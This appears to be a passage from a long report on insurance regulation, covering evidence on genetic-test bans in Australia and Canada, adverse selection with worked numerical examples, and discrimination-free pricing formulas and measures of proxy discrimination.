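
The best evidence on whether restrictions make people less afraid to take genetic tests or join research comes from Australia, and it is discouraging about voluntary restrictions. A-GLIMMER, a government-funded Monash University review of the insurers' moratorium, found in 2023 that genetic discrimination was continuing and that fear of it still deterred people from potentially life-saving tests and from research. The moratorium may have reassured some people, but it allowed insurers to ask about results for larger policies, and the industry enforced the rules itself.

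A statutory ban without limits might do better, since people can rely on it however much cover they later want. None of this evidence compares how many people took tests before and after such a ban, and Australia's ban is only two months old. The law requires a review after five years. To measure the ban's effect on testing, the review would need testing rates from before October 2026 and a way to account for the falling price of tests.

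## Predictions of adverse selection and what was observed

Insurers' main objection to bans on using genetic test results is that people who learn they are at high risk, and are allowed to withhold this from the insurer, have a reason to buy large policies at ordinary prices. Insurers have predicted this kind of adverse selection for bans on using other attributes too. Researchers have found it in some markets but not in others, and it has rarely been as costly as in the most pessimistic forecasts.

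### How a single price can unravel

Take 1,000 people who may each suffer a £10,000 loss in the coming year. The risk is 1% for 800 of them and 4% for the other 200, so the expected number of losses is 16, with 8 in each group. Insurers that break even and can tell the groups apart charge low-risk people £100 for full cover and high-risk people £400. Suppose half of each group buys at those prices.

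A law now forbids insurers to distinguish the groups. Suppose also that in either group, each extra £100 on the price reduces the share of people who buy by 12.5 percentage points. The average risk is 1.6%, so an insurer might start by charging everyone £160:

1. At £160, 340 low-risk and 160 high-risk people buy. Their claims average £196 each, so the insurer loses £36 a policy.
2. It raises the price to £196. Some customers leave, most of them low-risk, and the average cost of those who stay is just under £200.
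3. At £200, 300 low-risk and 150 high-risk people buy. Their claims average exactly £200, and the price stops rising.

If low-risk people were more sensitive to price, the market could end in the death spiral described earlier, with only high-risk people buying insurance, at a price of £400.

Customers can also respond by changing how much cover they buy. Hoy and Durnin (2012), in *The Potential Economic Impact of a Ban on the Use of Genetic Information*, imagine equal numbers of 40-year-olds with a 3% and a 5% chance of dying within ten years. If everyone buys the same amount of life insurance, the price is $4,000 per $100,000 of cover. If the high-risk group buys $300,000 each and the low-risk group buys $100,000 each, the price has to rise to $4,500, even though nobody has left the market.

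These predictions depend on the three conditions given earlier, that customers know their own risk, act on it and have a real choice about buying. They also require that the insurer be unable to sort customers by risk. A legal ban can create this fourth condition only if the insurer cannot infer the banned information from the data it may still use.

### Menus of policies and the cost of a ban

An insurer that cannot observe risk may still get customers to reveal it through their choice of policy. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) describes a model in which insurers offer one policy with full cover at a high rate and another with partial cover at a low rate. In the model, high-risk people choose full cover because they expect to need it, while low-risk people choose partial cover.

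The low-rate policy has to be small enough that high-risk people don't want it. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has £20,000, and their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth, a common way to represent dislike of risk. Let *c* be the fraction of the loss that the low-rate policy covers. A high-risk person is indifferent between the two policies when

ln(19,600) = 0.04 × ln(10,000 + 9,900*c*) + 0.96 × ln(20,000 − 100*c*)

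The left side is the satisfaction from full cover at £400, and the right side is the average satisfaction with and without a loss under the low-rate policy. The solution is about 0.25, so low-risk people can insure only a quarter of their loss, although they would pay £100 to insure all of it.

High-risk people pay £400 for full cover, as they did before the ban. In this model, the ban makes low-risk people worse off and helps nobody.

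In the model, a single price for everyone cannot last, because a rival can always offer slightly less cover at a lower rate and attract only the low-risk customers. If the two groups' risks are similar enough, separate policies are also unstable, and the market has no equilibrium. Real insurers often charge mixed groups one price, so the model explains insurers' incentives better than it predicts what a particular market will look like.

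Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow extended the efficiency argument in 1986 to attributes that predict risk imperfectly, such as sex. They showed that if classification costs insurers nothing, a government that taxes and subsidises policies can do at least as well without a ban as with one, because the people who gain from classification gain enough to compensate those who lose. But if no government pays this compensation, high-risk people pay more, and a ban may be the only help they get.

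Insurers can use menus of contracts only if they can stop customers from combining several small policies. Hoy and Durnin note that insurers can commonly do this in motor insurance and in most health and disability insurance, but not in life insurance. They also thought genetic risks were too rare to make menus worthwhile, since a single price for everyone would barely exceed the cost of insuring low-risk people.

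The range of contracts insurers offer may matter more for annuities, which pay an income for life. Women live longer on average, so a ban on using sex should transfer money from men to women. In 2009, Amy Finkelstein, James Poterba and Casey Rothschild modelled such a ban in Britain's compulsory annuity market and calculated that insurers could undo up to half of the transfer by redesigning their contracts. Buyers in that market had to purchase an annuity, so the transfer would shrink because of which contracts they chose.

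### Counting the losses that insurance pays for

In the example with a single price of £200, the number of policies falls from 500 to 450. Economists usually treat this as a cost of the ban. Thomas, in *Some Novel Perspectives on Risk Classification*, suggests that policymakers look instead at loss coverage, the share of a population's expected losses that is insured. For groups numbered *i*,

loss coverage = Σ nᵢdᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢrᵢ

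where nᵢ is the number of people in the group, dᵢ is the share of them who buy, and rᵢ is their risk. By this measure, one high-risk buyer counts as much as four low-risk buyers, because insurers expect to pay that buyer four times as much.

The table adds a second possible response to the ban, in which low-risk people are more sensitive to price and high-risk people less so:

| | Separate prices | One price, mild selection | One price, strong selection |
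|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £100 and £400 | £200 | £215 |
| Low-risk buyers | 400 | 300 | 200 |
| High-risk buyers | 100 | 150 | 125 |
| Expected losses insured, out of 16 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Loss coverage | 50% | 56% | 44% |

With mild selection, 100 low-risk people, with one expected loss among them, stop buying insurance, and 50 high-risk people, with two expected losses among them, start. Insurance therefore pays for more of the population's losses than before the ban, although fewer people have it. With strong selection, 200 low-risk people stop buying insurance and only 25 high-risk people start, so insurance pays for less of the population's losses than before the ban.

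Some adverse selection can therefore benefit the public, and a ban that is predicted to raise the average price will not necessarily do harm. Whether it does depends on how strongly each group responds to price.

Loss coverage is an incomplete measure of welfare. It leaves out who pays for the cover and gives little weight to the peace of mind of low-risk people, who are unlikely to claim. Someone who thinks reassurance is the main benefit of insurance could reasonably object to counting a low-risk buyer as a quarter of a high-risk one. But for life insurance that supports a family after a death, counting the losses paid seems closer to what the public wants from the market.

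### Forecasts for genetic test bans

Before Canada adopted its ban, its Privacy Commissioner asked for two assessments. In one, the actuary Angus Macdonald ran simulations, which suggested that prices would rise by about 3% at most if people could hide all single-gene disorders. In the other, Hoy and Durnin relied on Macdonald's assessment and concluded that a ban would probably have no significant negative effect on insurers or the market in the near term. They warned that cheaper and more predictive tests could change their conclusion.

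A 2014 report by the actuary Robert Howard for the Canadian Institute of Actuaries was much more pessimistic. Haçarız, Kleinow and Macdonald (2024), in *Lapse-Supported Life Insurance and Adverse Selection*, compare it with two other forecasts:

| Forecast | Disorders and cover | Assumed purchases by high-risk people | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald and Yu, 2011 | Six disorders, cover to age 60 | Mainly ordinary amounts | Under 1% of premiums, except in extreme cases |
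| Howard, 2014 | Thirteen disorders, cover that can continue to age 100 | 75% buy ten times the normal amount | About 12% of premiums |
| Lombardo, 2018 | Howard's analysis adapted to the United States | More than four times the average amount | Under 1% of claims at first, over 5% after 30 years |

Most of the disagreement is about how high-risk people would behave. Haçarız and colleagues distinguish precautionary selection, in which high-risk people are more likely to buy an ordinary policy, from speculative selection, in which they buy an abnormally large one as a gamble. They find that the cost of selection is almost exactly proportional to the amount of cover that high-risk people buy. By that rule, Howard's figure of 12% would fall to roughly 1% if high-risk people bought ordinary amounts.

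Insurers can prevent speculative purchases without genetic tests by asking, for example, why a person on an average income wants ten times the usual cover. Haçarız and colleagues predict very large losses only where insurers make few such financial checks, or where investors pay people to take out policies.

The same work identifies a risk specific to some life policies. Canadian "Term to 100" policies pay nothing to customers who stop paying premiums, and insurers set prices on the assumption that many will stop. In one example, this assumption reduces the annual premium for a 35-year-old man from £3,744 to £2,322. A customer who knows he is likely to die early has good reason to keep paying, so the insurer loses money both from his early claim and from his keeping a policy it priced on the assumption that many customers would give theirs up.

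Haçarız and colleagues calculated the cost if one new policyholder in 1,000 has five times the normal death rate and the insurer cannot tell which one:

| Cover bought by high-risk people | Cost if they stop paying as often as others | Cost if they never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal amount | 0.3% of premiums | 0.7% |
| Four times normal | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Ten times normal | 2.6% | 6.6% |

For comparison, if 5% of ordinary customers gave up their policies each year instead of the expected 6%, the insurer would lose 9.6% of premiums even without genetic selection. An insurer that sells these policies has reason to worry about a ban, but its own pricing makes it vulnerable.

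In Australia, a report for the Actuaries Institute's 2017 summit also forecast adverse selection. *Should Australia Ban the Use of Genetic Test Results in Life Insurance?* argues that the report relied on worst-case assumptions that are unlikely to hold. Testing these forecasts against claims will take a long time, because the costs in Lombardo's forecast pass 5% only after three decades and Canada's ban is nine years old.

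### What people bought

Studies of buying behaviour test the assumption that people who know they are high-risk are more likely to buy insurance. The clearest evidence comes from Huntington's disease. In 2010, Emily Oster and colleagues reported that Americans who carried the mutation that causes it were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term care insurance. Carriers were also more likely to own it than people from affected families who had tested negative, so growing up in an affected family does not fully explain the difference.

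Two smaller studies by Cathleen Zick and colleagues had contrasting results. In 2000, they reported on 105 women in a study of BRCA1 testing. Women who tested positive did not buy more life insurance than women who had not been tested. In 2005, they reported on 148 healthy people in a randomised trial of testing for APOE, a gene that affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. People who learned that they had the riskier variant were almost six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance as people who did not learn their result. The two groups did not differ significantly in their purchases of life, health or disability insurance.

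The type of insurance probably explains much of this. Alzheimer's and Huntington's diseases often lead to years of care, which long-term care insurance covers. A woman with a BRCA1 variant can reduce her risk through screening or surgery, and she may have no dependants who need a payout. But the samples are small, and the BRCA1 study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Strong selection by a few people need not affect prices much. If 1 person in 10,000 carries a variant, costs ten times the average to insure and is five times as likely to buy insurance as everyone else, carriers raise the average cost by less than half a percent. If instead a quarter of the population has a variant that doubles their cost, and they are twice as likely to buy as everyone else, the average cost is 12% higher than if both groups were equally likely to buy. Common variants could therefore raise prices more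 than rare ones, but only if they predict claims well and people know they have them.

Polygenic risk scores do not meet the first of those conditions well. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* points out that almost everyone has a high score for some diseases and a low score for others, and that the scores predict disease less well than tests for single-gene disorders. It concludes that the effect on the market is unlikely to be substantial, but this is a judgement, since the Canadian studies did not model these scores.

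Insurers' experience also suggests that adverse selection has had modest effects so far. In *Japanese insurers’ attitudes toward adverse selection and genetic discrimination*, seven of nine insurance employees interviewed did not consider it a significant problem, because it was not affecting profits. In the accompanying survey, 60% of respondents named applicants who hide a current illness as their greatest concern. Thomas's review of empirical studies found that adverse selection is often hard to observe.

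Adverse selection can be severe when all four conditions hold. Hoy and Durnin report that when private health insurers in Australia could not charge older people more, older people joined in disproportionate numbers, while younger and healthier people relied on public insurance. The private plan stopped being viable. Age strongly predicts medical costs, everyone knows their own age, and public insurance gave young people an easy alternative.

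#### German health insurance

The response to unisex pricing in Germany was much milder. Most Germans have public health insurance and pay contributions based on income. Some groups, such as the self-employed and people with high incomes, may choose private insurance, which charges by individual risk. Women have higher average health costs, so when the European ban took effect in December 2012, private insurance became relatively cheaper for them.

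Huang and Salm (2018), in *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection*, used a household survey covering 2004 to 2015 to study who switched from public to private insurance. Before the ban was announced, women were 0.6 percentage points less likely than similar men to switch in a given year. The ban closed two-thirds of that gap. It closed the gap completely among self-employed people, but had no significant effect on civil servants, whose subsidies make private insurance attractive at almost any price.

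This was adverse selection for the private insurers, because the customers they gained cost more on average. The public system benefited, because private insurers had been attracting a disproportionate number of men, who cost less, and the ban reduced that advantage.

The result calls for caution because Huang and Salm also estimated a rise of 0.5 points for women in 2010, before the court had ruled, although that estimate was much less precise. They found no significant change in movement back to public insurance, which the law restricts, or in the number of doctor visits by privately insured people. The ban changed who joined, but the study does not show that it noticeably raised private insurers' costs.

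### What inference does to selection

The simple theory and the main calculations by Haçarız and colleagues assume that the insurer cannot identify high-risk customers. But an insurer with good proxies has some information about who they are. Haçarız and colleagues note that insurers allowed to use family history still know something about an applicant's genes.

A proxy reduces adverse selection by tying price to risk again. High-risk people no longer get a bargain, so fewer of them rush to buy, and low-risk people no longer overpay, so fewer of them leave. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* describes closing the information gap between customer and insurer as one way to overcome adverse selection. But the ban was meant to give high-risk people that bargain, and inference that removes selection completely also ends the transfer from low-risk customers that funds it.

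Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 people in the earlier example may not use the attribute itself but has one of two imperfect proxies for it, and charges a break-even price in each class that the proxy creates. The poor proxy flags 100 of the 200 high-risk people and 100 of the 800 low-risk people. The better one flags 160 high-risk and 40 low-risk people. Assume that the number of buyers in each group changes linearly with price and matches the figures in the loss-coverage table. The transfer is the amount by which high-risk buyers' premiums fall short of their expected claims.

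| Selection and inference | Low-risk buyers | High-risk buyers | Loss coverage | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, no proxy | 300 | 150 | 56% | £30,000 |
| Mild, poor proxy | 317 | 140 | 55% | £23,700 |
| Mild, better proxy | 361 | 118 | 52% | £10,900 |
| Strong, no proxy | 200 | 125 | 44% | £23,100 |
| Strong, poor proxy | 257 | 116 | 45% | £15,800 |
| Strong, better proxy | 343 | 108 | 48% | £7,600 |
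| Either, perfect proxy | 400 | 100 | 50% | £0 |

Better inference always brings the market closer to what it was before the ban, so the transfer to high-risk people shrinks. Loss coverage rises where adverse selection would have been strong, because the ban had reduced it, and falls where selection would have been mild, because the ban had increased it.

If an insurer's remaining data predict risk as well as the banned attribute did, the ban gives customers no information advantage to exploit, so the insurer cannot consistently claim that it will cause ruinous selection. But a regulator that stops insurers from using those data as proxies will bring back whatever selection the proxies had been preventing.

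#### Noisy proxies

Sorting customers by a noisy proxy mostly shifts adverse selection into the resulting classes rather than removing it. Customers in each class still know more about their own risk than the insurer does, and the class flagged as high-risk contains a far higher proportion of high-risk people than the population as a whole.

With mild selection and the poor proxy, flagged people pay £318 and everyone else pays £164. Of the 100 low-risk people wrongly flagged, about 23 buy insurance, compared with about 38 under a single price and 50 without any ban. With strong selection, no price below £400 covers the flagged class's claims, so a small death spiral leaves all the low-risk people in that class uninsured, while the rest of the market becomes more stable.

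A ban on using genetic test results could cause adverse selection among families with Huntington's disease. Suppose an insurer knows which applicants have an affected parent but may not use their test results. If half of these applicants carry the gene, and carriers are five times as likely to buy insurance, five-sixths of the buyers in this group will be carriers. The group's break-even price will be close to the cost of insuring a carrier. The ban will hardly affect other customers, but a relative without the gene who cannot use a negative result will be charged a price that reflects almost the full risk of the disease.

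A forecast that adverse selection will add less than 1% to average premiums across a whole market may be correct even if a few hundred families bear most of the cost.

#### What low selection can mean

Adverse selection may be low after a ban because the attribute is rare or people do not act on what they know, in which case the ban may be working well. It may also be low because insurers inferred the attribute from other data, so high-risk people gained nothing from the ban. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by studying who buys insurance unless they also examine prices.

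Huang and Salm observed women in Germany moving to private insurance after the ban, which is indirect evidence that the ban changed relative prices. Women would have had little reason to move if insurers had used proxies to keep charging them as much as before. Women's private premiums also fell relative to men's once Huang and Salm excluded civil servants, but their survey contained too little information about each plan to measure the change reliably.

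### Insurers who know more than their customers

In the cases discussed so far, an insurer with the best possible proxy learns only what its customers already know about their risks. But an insurer with millions of medical and purchasing records may know things about customers' risks that the customers don't. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses this situation.

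In the model, a customer knows one fact about himself, such as whether he has unhealthy habits. He may also have a hidden physical vulnerability. Only the insurer knows how often the two go together, and therefore how much the customer's habits reveal about his risk. The insurer has no competitors and chooses which policies to offer and how much to disclose about this correlation.

An insurer that knows how customers' habits correlate with their risk faces a trade-off. Finely tailored policies let it charge different customers different prices, but the policies it offers also give customers clues about what it knows. If customers interpret those clues correctly, the insurer does best by concealing the correlation when it falls within a certain range and fully disclosing it otherwise. Within that range, customers come to believe that their habits reveal nothing about their risk. Their private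 knowledge of those habits is then of no use to them, and the insurer sells everyone full cover at the highest price they will accept.

The results are worse when customers believe whatever the insurer tells them. The insurer then profits by misleading them about which group is at risk. It sells a lot of expensive cover to people who are unlikely to claim and little to people who are likely to. This reverses the pattern of adverse selection, in which the people most likely to claim buy the most cover.

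The example of the 1,000 people can show why Brunnermeier and colleagues' argument matters for an attribute ban, although they do not model one. Suppose nobody knows which group they belong to, and everyone assumes their risk is the average, 1.6%. Half of them buy if the price matches that estimate, and each £100 above or below it changes the share by 12.5 percentage points, as before.

If a ban works and the insurer infers nothing, the premium is £160 for everyone. Half of each group buys, which covers 50% of losses. There is no adverse selection because nobody has private knowledge to act on. High-risk buyers receive a transfer of £24,000.

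If the insurer can identify each group perfectly, it charges low-risk people £100 and high-risk people £400, even if competition leaves it no profit. £100 looks cheap to people who think their risk is average, and £400 looks very expensive. About 460 low-risk people buy insurance, but only 40 high-risk people do. Loss coverage falls to 39%, lower than in the example of strong adverse selection. If customers understood that a high quote meant a high risk, half of each group would buy and loss coverage would return to 50%, but the transfer would still be zero.

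There was no adverse selection in this case, so the usual defence of risk-based pricing, that it prevents adverse selection, does not apply. That defence applies best to risks that people know about and insurers do not, such as a recent positive test for Huntington's disease, and poorly to risks that an insurer finds in data customers have never seen.

*Supplementary appendix to Inverse Selection* (Brunnermeier and colleagues, 2026) finds that forcing the insurer to disclose its statistical knowledge to customers helps them but reduces the total amount of insurance sold, because they can then use their private knowledge again. Competition from ordinary insurers without the same data also helps customers and, under the appendix's assumptions, increases the amount of insurance sold.

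These results come from a stylised model with two possible values for each characteristic and, in the main version, a single insurer. The model makes a prediction that researchers could test with insurers' records. People with more cover should have more claims than similar people with less cover where customers know more than insurers, but fewer where insurers know more and customers don't learn from the policies they are offered.

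## Pricing formulas that keep permitted data from standing in for the banned attribute

When an insurer deletes a banned attribute from its data, its model shifts part of the attribute's effect onto the variables that correlate with it. In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed keeping the attribute in the model during estimation and removing it only when setting prices.

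### Estimate with the attribute, then average it out

The insurer first fits a model to past claims using both the permitted data and the banned attribute, so that the permitted data no longer pick up the attribute's effect. It then predicts each customer's cost under every possible value of the attribute and averages those predictions using the same weights for everyone.

*Discrimination-free insurance pricing* gives the general formula, and the paper acknowledges that Pope and Sydnor's procedure is essentially the same. The discrimination-free price is

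h\*(X) = Σ μ(X, d) P\*(d)

where μ(X, d) is the best-estimate price for a customer with permitted data X and attribute d, and P\*(d) is the weight on that value of the attribute. The unawareness price has the same form, but its weights, P(d | X), change with the customer's permitted data. The usual choice for P\*(d) is the proportion of all customers who have the attribute.

The paper illustrates the formula with invented health insurance data. If every claim costs £1,000, the figures are:

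| Customers | Years of cover | Claims | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who smoke | 133 | 32 | £241 |
| Men who smoke | 24 | 4 | £167 |
| Women who don't smoke | 131 | 28 | £214 |
| Men who don't smoke | 301 | 48 | £159 |

Smoking adds £27 to a woman's expected cost and £7 to a man's. But women make up 85% of the smokers and only 30% of the non-smokers, so an insurer that leaves sex out of its pricing formula will charge smokers £229 and non-smokers £176. The £53 difference is more than smoking adds to the expected cost of either sex.

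Women account for 44.8% of all cover, so the discrimination-free price gives the women's cost a weight of 0.448 and the men's a weight of 0.552:

- smokers: 0.448 × £241 + 0.552 × £167 = £200
- non-smokers: 0.448 × £214 + 0.552 × £159 = £184

If two women are alike except that one smokes, the smoker pays £53 more under the unawareness price and £16 more under the discrimination-free price. The £37 difference is a charge for the higher probability that a smoker is a woman, even though both customers are women.

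Smoking stays in the price because it raises claims. An insurer could also prevent proxying by ignoring smoking, but it would then have to charge everyone £190. Pope and Sydnor's main argument for their method is that it removes proxy effects while predicting better than a model that leaves out the contested variables.

### Making premiums add up to claims

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Insurance Pricing* that unawareness prices bring in, on average, exactly the expected cost of claims. In the smoking example, unawareness prices raise £112,000, the same as total claims. The discrimination-free prices raise about £110,800, which is 1.1% too little.

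The shortfall arises because women cost £74 more than men among smokers but only £54 more among non-smokers. The formula prices smokers as if 45% of them were women, when 85% are. It therefore undercharges smokers by about £4,600 in total and overcharges non-smokers by only £3,400. If the cost difference were the same in both groups, the two errors would cancel out.

The insurer can correct this by raising the women's weight from 44.8% to 48.3%. Smokers then pay £202, non-smokers pay £186, and premiums match claims again. The weights are still the same for every customer, so smoking still doesn't stand in for sex in the price. Lindholm and colleagues accept balancing the portfolio as a reason to depart from the usual weights.

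Sometimes no set of weights makes premiums match claims. Suppose claims average £200 per man and £100 per woman in the city, and the reverse in the country. Each place has 100 customers, and men make up 80% of them in the city and 20% in the country. Claims total £36,000, but premiums total £30,000 whatever the weights, so the insurer would have to raise every price by a fifth.

Either correction makes prices depend on the insurer's mix of customers. This violates the strict definition in *What is fair?*, under which a customer's price should stay the same if only the relationship between the attribute and the permitted data changes. Lindholm and colleagues decline to recommend a related price adjustment for this reason. In the smoking example, though, the violation amounts to about £2 a customer, which seems acceptable if it keeps the insurer solvent.

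### What the method costs

Discrimination-free prices predict claims less accurately than unawareness prices. Lindholm and colleagues measured the loss on 100,000 simulated health policies, in which women were 45% of customers and 80% of smokers. Deleting sex moved prices away from the best estimate, and averaging over it to get discrimination-free prices moved them 25% further. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the ban on using sex, and a smaller part from preventing other data from standing in for it.

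The correction can also rest on very little data. In the smoking example, men who smoke had only four claims, yet their cost makes up more than half the weight in every smoker's price. Two more or two fewer claims, which could easily happen by chance, would move that price by £46, while the correction lowers it by only £29. The better the proxy, the fewer customers break the pattern, and the less reliable the correction becomes. If every smoker were a woman, the insurer would have no male smokers from whom to estimate a price.

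Competition is another problem. Suppose one insurer charges the corrected prices of £202 for smokers and £186 for non-smokers, while a rival charges the unawareness prices of £229 and £176. Non-smokers save £10 by moving to the rival, and the first insurer keeps the smokers and loses £27 on each. This is adverse selection, although customers only have to compare quotes and don't need to know anything about their own risk.

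An insurer is therefore unlikely to adopt the method unless its rivals must do so too. Even then, non-smokers would cost insurers less than they paid in premiums and smokers would cost more, so every insurer would have a reason to direct its advertising at non-smokers.

The last drawback of these formulas is that insurers need to collect the banned attribute. Prince and Schwarcz's list of possible remedies includes compulsory collection of data on protected groups and models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables. Such models usually need that data. Lindholm and colleagues call it an "apparent paradox" that an insurer needs to know the attribute to stop a model from inferring it.

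The insurer needs the banned attribute only for the past customers whose claims it uses to fit the model. It can quote a price to a new applicant from permitted data alone. But somebody must still hold records of that attribute, and customers have to trust that nobody will use those records for anything else.

### Working with incomplete or uncertain records

**Missing records.** An insurer that knows the attribute for only some customers could fit the model to those customers and ignore the rest, but that would waste most of its claims data. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that learns from everyone. From a customer's permitted data, the network estimates the cost for each value of the attribute and the probability of each value. Together these give an unawareness price. Training reduces three errors at the same time:

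- the error in the estimated cost, for customers whose attribute the insurer knows;
- the error in the estimated probabilities, for those same customers;
- the error in the unawareness price, for all customers.

The third lets customers with no recorded attribute contribute to the model. Lindholm and colleagues call this a multi-task network because it learns to predict both claims and the attribute. They compared it with an ordinary network trained only on complete records, using their simulated health policies. The table shows how far each network's prices were from the true discrimination-free prices, with lower numbers being better:

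| Records with sex missing | Ordinary network | Multi-task network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 70%, at random | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 80% among smokers aged 45 or under | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 90% among smokers aged 45 or under | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The multi-task network did better when the insurer knew the sex of fewer than about half its customers, and its advantage grew when that information was missing more often for some groups than others. But these uneven gaps depended only on age and smoking, which the network had as inputs. People who decline to state their ethnicity may differ from others in ways that the permitted data don't capture, and the simulation did not test that case. To use the network, an insurer must also build a model that guesses each customer's sex, which is the inference the ban is meant to make harmless.

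Zhang and colleagues propose a way to fit the model without knowing anyone's true attribute. It uses randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, so that each record contains the true value with a given probability and a false one otherwise. A trusted third party holds these noisy records, receives claims and permitted data from the insurer, fits the model and returns the prices.

The method works because noise shrinks the differences between groups by a predictable amount. Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of men, who cost £600 each, and women, who cost £400 each, and 80% of the records of sex are correct. Customers recorded as men then cost £560 on average, and those recorded as women cost £440. The apparent gap of £120 is 60% of the real one, so the third party divides by 0.6 to recover £200. When the two groups are equal in size and each record is correct with probability *q*,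 the apparent gap is 2*q* − 1 times the real one.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors, by 1.7 times when *q* is 0.8 and by 2.5 times when it is 0.7. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.8 reduced accuracy only slightly, but lowering it to 0.7 reduced accuracy more sharply. More privacy therefore makes prices less accurate unless the insurer has more customers.

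The third party may not know *q*, but it can estimate it if the permitted data include at least one near-perfect proxy for the attribute. It checks how often the noisy records are right for customers whose attribute is clear from the proxy. Underestimating *q* distorts the estimated gap more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true value is 0.7, a real gap of £200 appears as £80 in the noisy records. A third party that assumes 0.77 will estimate the gap at £148, while one that assumes 0.63 will estimate it at £308. When Zhang and colleagues tried the method on data about 1,338 Americans with health insurance, their estimates of *q* were all too low.

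An insurer with no records of its customers' race could use BISG to estimate it from names and addresses. Zhang and colleagues mention such estimates as another source of noise, but their correction assumes that errors are unrelated to the permitted data and to claims. BISG violates that assumption because its errors depend on address, which is a rating factor.

An insurer that treats estimates of a banned attribute as true will leave much of the proxying in place. Suppose Black drivers cost $100 more to insure than others wherever they live, and make up 80% of drivers in one district and 20% in another of the same size. The unawareness price, based on district alone, is $60 higher in the first district. If the insurer knew everyone's true race, it could remove the whole $60 by averaging over race. If it instead guesses race from surnames, and is right for 80% of each group in both districts,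 averaging over the guesses still leaves the price $44 higher in the first district. This is because district still predicts race among drivers with the same label. Of the drivers labelled as not Black, half in the first district are Black, compared with 6% in the second.

### Measuring proxying in existing prices

A regulator or auditor may want to know how much proxying an insurer's current prices contain. Lindholm and colleagues published a measure in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2026. They count a price as free of proxying if it consists of a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of best-estimate prices, with the same weights for every customer. The weights cannot be negative or add up to more than 1. For any price π(X), the measure is

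PD(π) = min E[(π(X) − c − Σ μ(X, d) v(d))²] / Var(π(X))

The minimum is over the fixed amount c and the weights v(d). The auditor finds the price without proxying that is closest to the actual price, and calculates the fraction of the variance in actual prices that it does not explain. The result is 0 if there is no proxying and can be as high as 1.

In the smoking example, a price without proxying can include a surcharge for smokers of at most £27, which is what smoking costs for women. The unawareness price includes a £53 surcharge, so half of it has no explanation. The measure squares that half, which gives a PD of about 0.25.

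An auditor can apply the measure without knowing how the insurer set its prices, but still needs best-estimate prices, which require data on the banned attribute.

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to confidential motor insurance data in which they had earlier found proxying against young members of one ethnic group. The data date from around 2000 and include 41,608 claims. The insurer recorded ethnicity but did not use it to set prices. The researchers found a PD of 0.0028 for the unawareness price.

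That figure looks small partly because the measure uses squares. Its square root is about 0.05, so proxying typically distorted prices by about 5% of their standard deviation. Proxying was worst for drivers aged around 20 in the ethnic group with the most claims, which had 36 per 100 years of cover, compared with 23 to 26 in the other four groups. For some customers, it raised the predicted number of claims by up to 6 per 100 years of cover, when the portfolio average was 25.

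The researchers can also calculate how much each rating factor contributes to the measure. They did not name the factor that contributed most on its own, but one of its categories contained 17% of the worst-affected group and less than 2% of every other group. Mahony notes in Bayes Business School's announcement of the research that some factors reduced proxying, so an insurer that dropped every factor correlated with ethnicity might increase it.

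#### Testing a model without refitting it

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, developed a different measure, which separates what a factor reveals about claims from what it reveals about the attribute. It enters the customer's permitted data twice:

ν(x, x′) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x′)

The first entry, x, determines the expected cost for each value of the attribute, and the second, x′, determines how likely each value is. If both contain the customer's real data, the formula gives the unawareness price. The auditor changes a factor in one entry at a time. Changing it in x shows its direct effect on the price, and changing it in x′ shows its proxy effect.

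For sex and a numerical factor such as age, the proxy effect is

PEᵢ(x) = ∂h(x)/∂xᵢ × (μ(x, woman) − μ(x, man))

where h(x) is the probability that a customer with permitted data x is a woman. The first term is how fast that probability changes with the factor, and the second is how much more a woman costs than a man with the same data. If either is zero, there is no proxying. For factors with categories, such as smoking, the researchers add up the effects along a path from one category to the other. By that method, the proxy effect accounts for about £35 of the £53 surcharge in the smoking example.

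The auditor needs one model of costs by sex and another that predicts sex, but does not have to refit any model to test each change. Abootalebi and colleagues tried the measure on two real portfolios. In one, a motor portfolio of 100,000 policies, they tested age as a proxy for sex, and its proxy effect was much smaller than its direct effect. When they altered the data to make the link between age and sex ten times as steep, the proxy effect grew about tenfold but remained smaller than the direct effect.

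The second portfolio had about 172,600 records and eleven rating factors. Abootalebi and colleagues changed one factor at a time for 1,000 customers. The median direct effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. One change in twenty had a proxy effect above 1.11%. Predictions of customers' sex from the rating factors were correct only 58% of the time, which would correspond to a proxied share of about 3% under the rule given earlier.

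These results are consistent with the German motor study, which also found that ordinary rating factors were weak proxies for sex. Abootalebi and colleagues warn against generalising from these results, because the strength of a proxy depends on the attribute, the type of insurance and the insurer's customers.

### Group gaps and the choice of permitted data

The discrimination-free price removes proxying, but it does not equalise what groups pay. In the smoking example, the average woman pays £67 more than the average man if the insurer uses sex, £23 more if it leaves sex out and £7 more at the discrimination-free price. This £7 gap remains because women in the example smoke more than men.

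In the motor data with ethnicity, much more of the difference remained. Lindholm and colleagues calculated the fraction of the variance in prices that lay between ethnic groups:

UF(π) = Var(E[π(X) | D]) / Var(π(X))

The figure was 0.089 for best-estimate prices, 0.064 for unawareness prices and 0.053 for discrimination-free prices. After the insurer had stopped using ethnicity, removing the proxying reduced the figure by only about a sixth. This is a serious limitation if a ban is meant to counter the effects of past discrimination.

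Closing the price gap between groups completely can require an insurer to use sex directly, which a ban forbids. One common technique gives every group the same distribution of prices by matching ranks, so that the median woman pays the same as the median man. The insurer has to know each customer's sex to set prices this way, and may charge a man and a woman different amounts even though their permitted data are identical.

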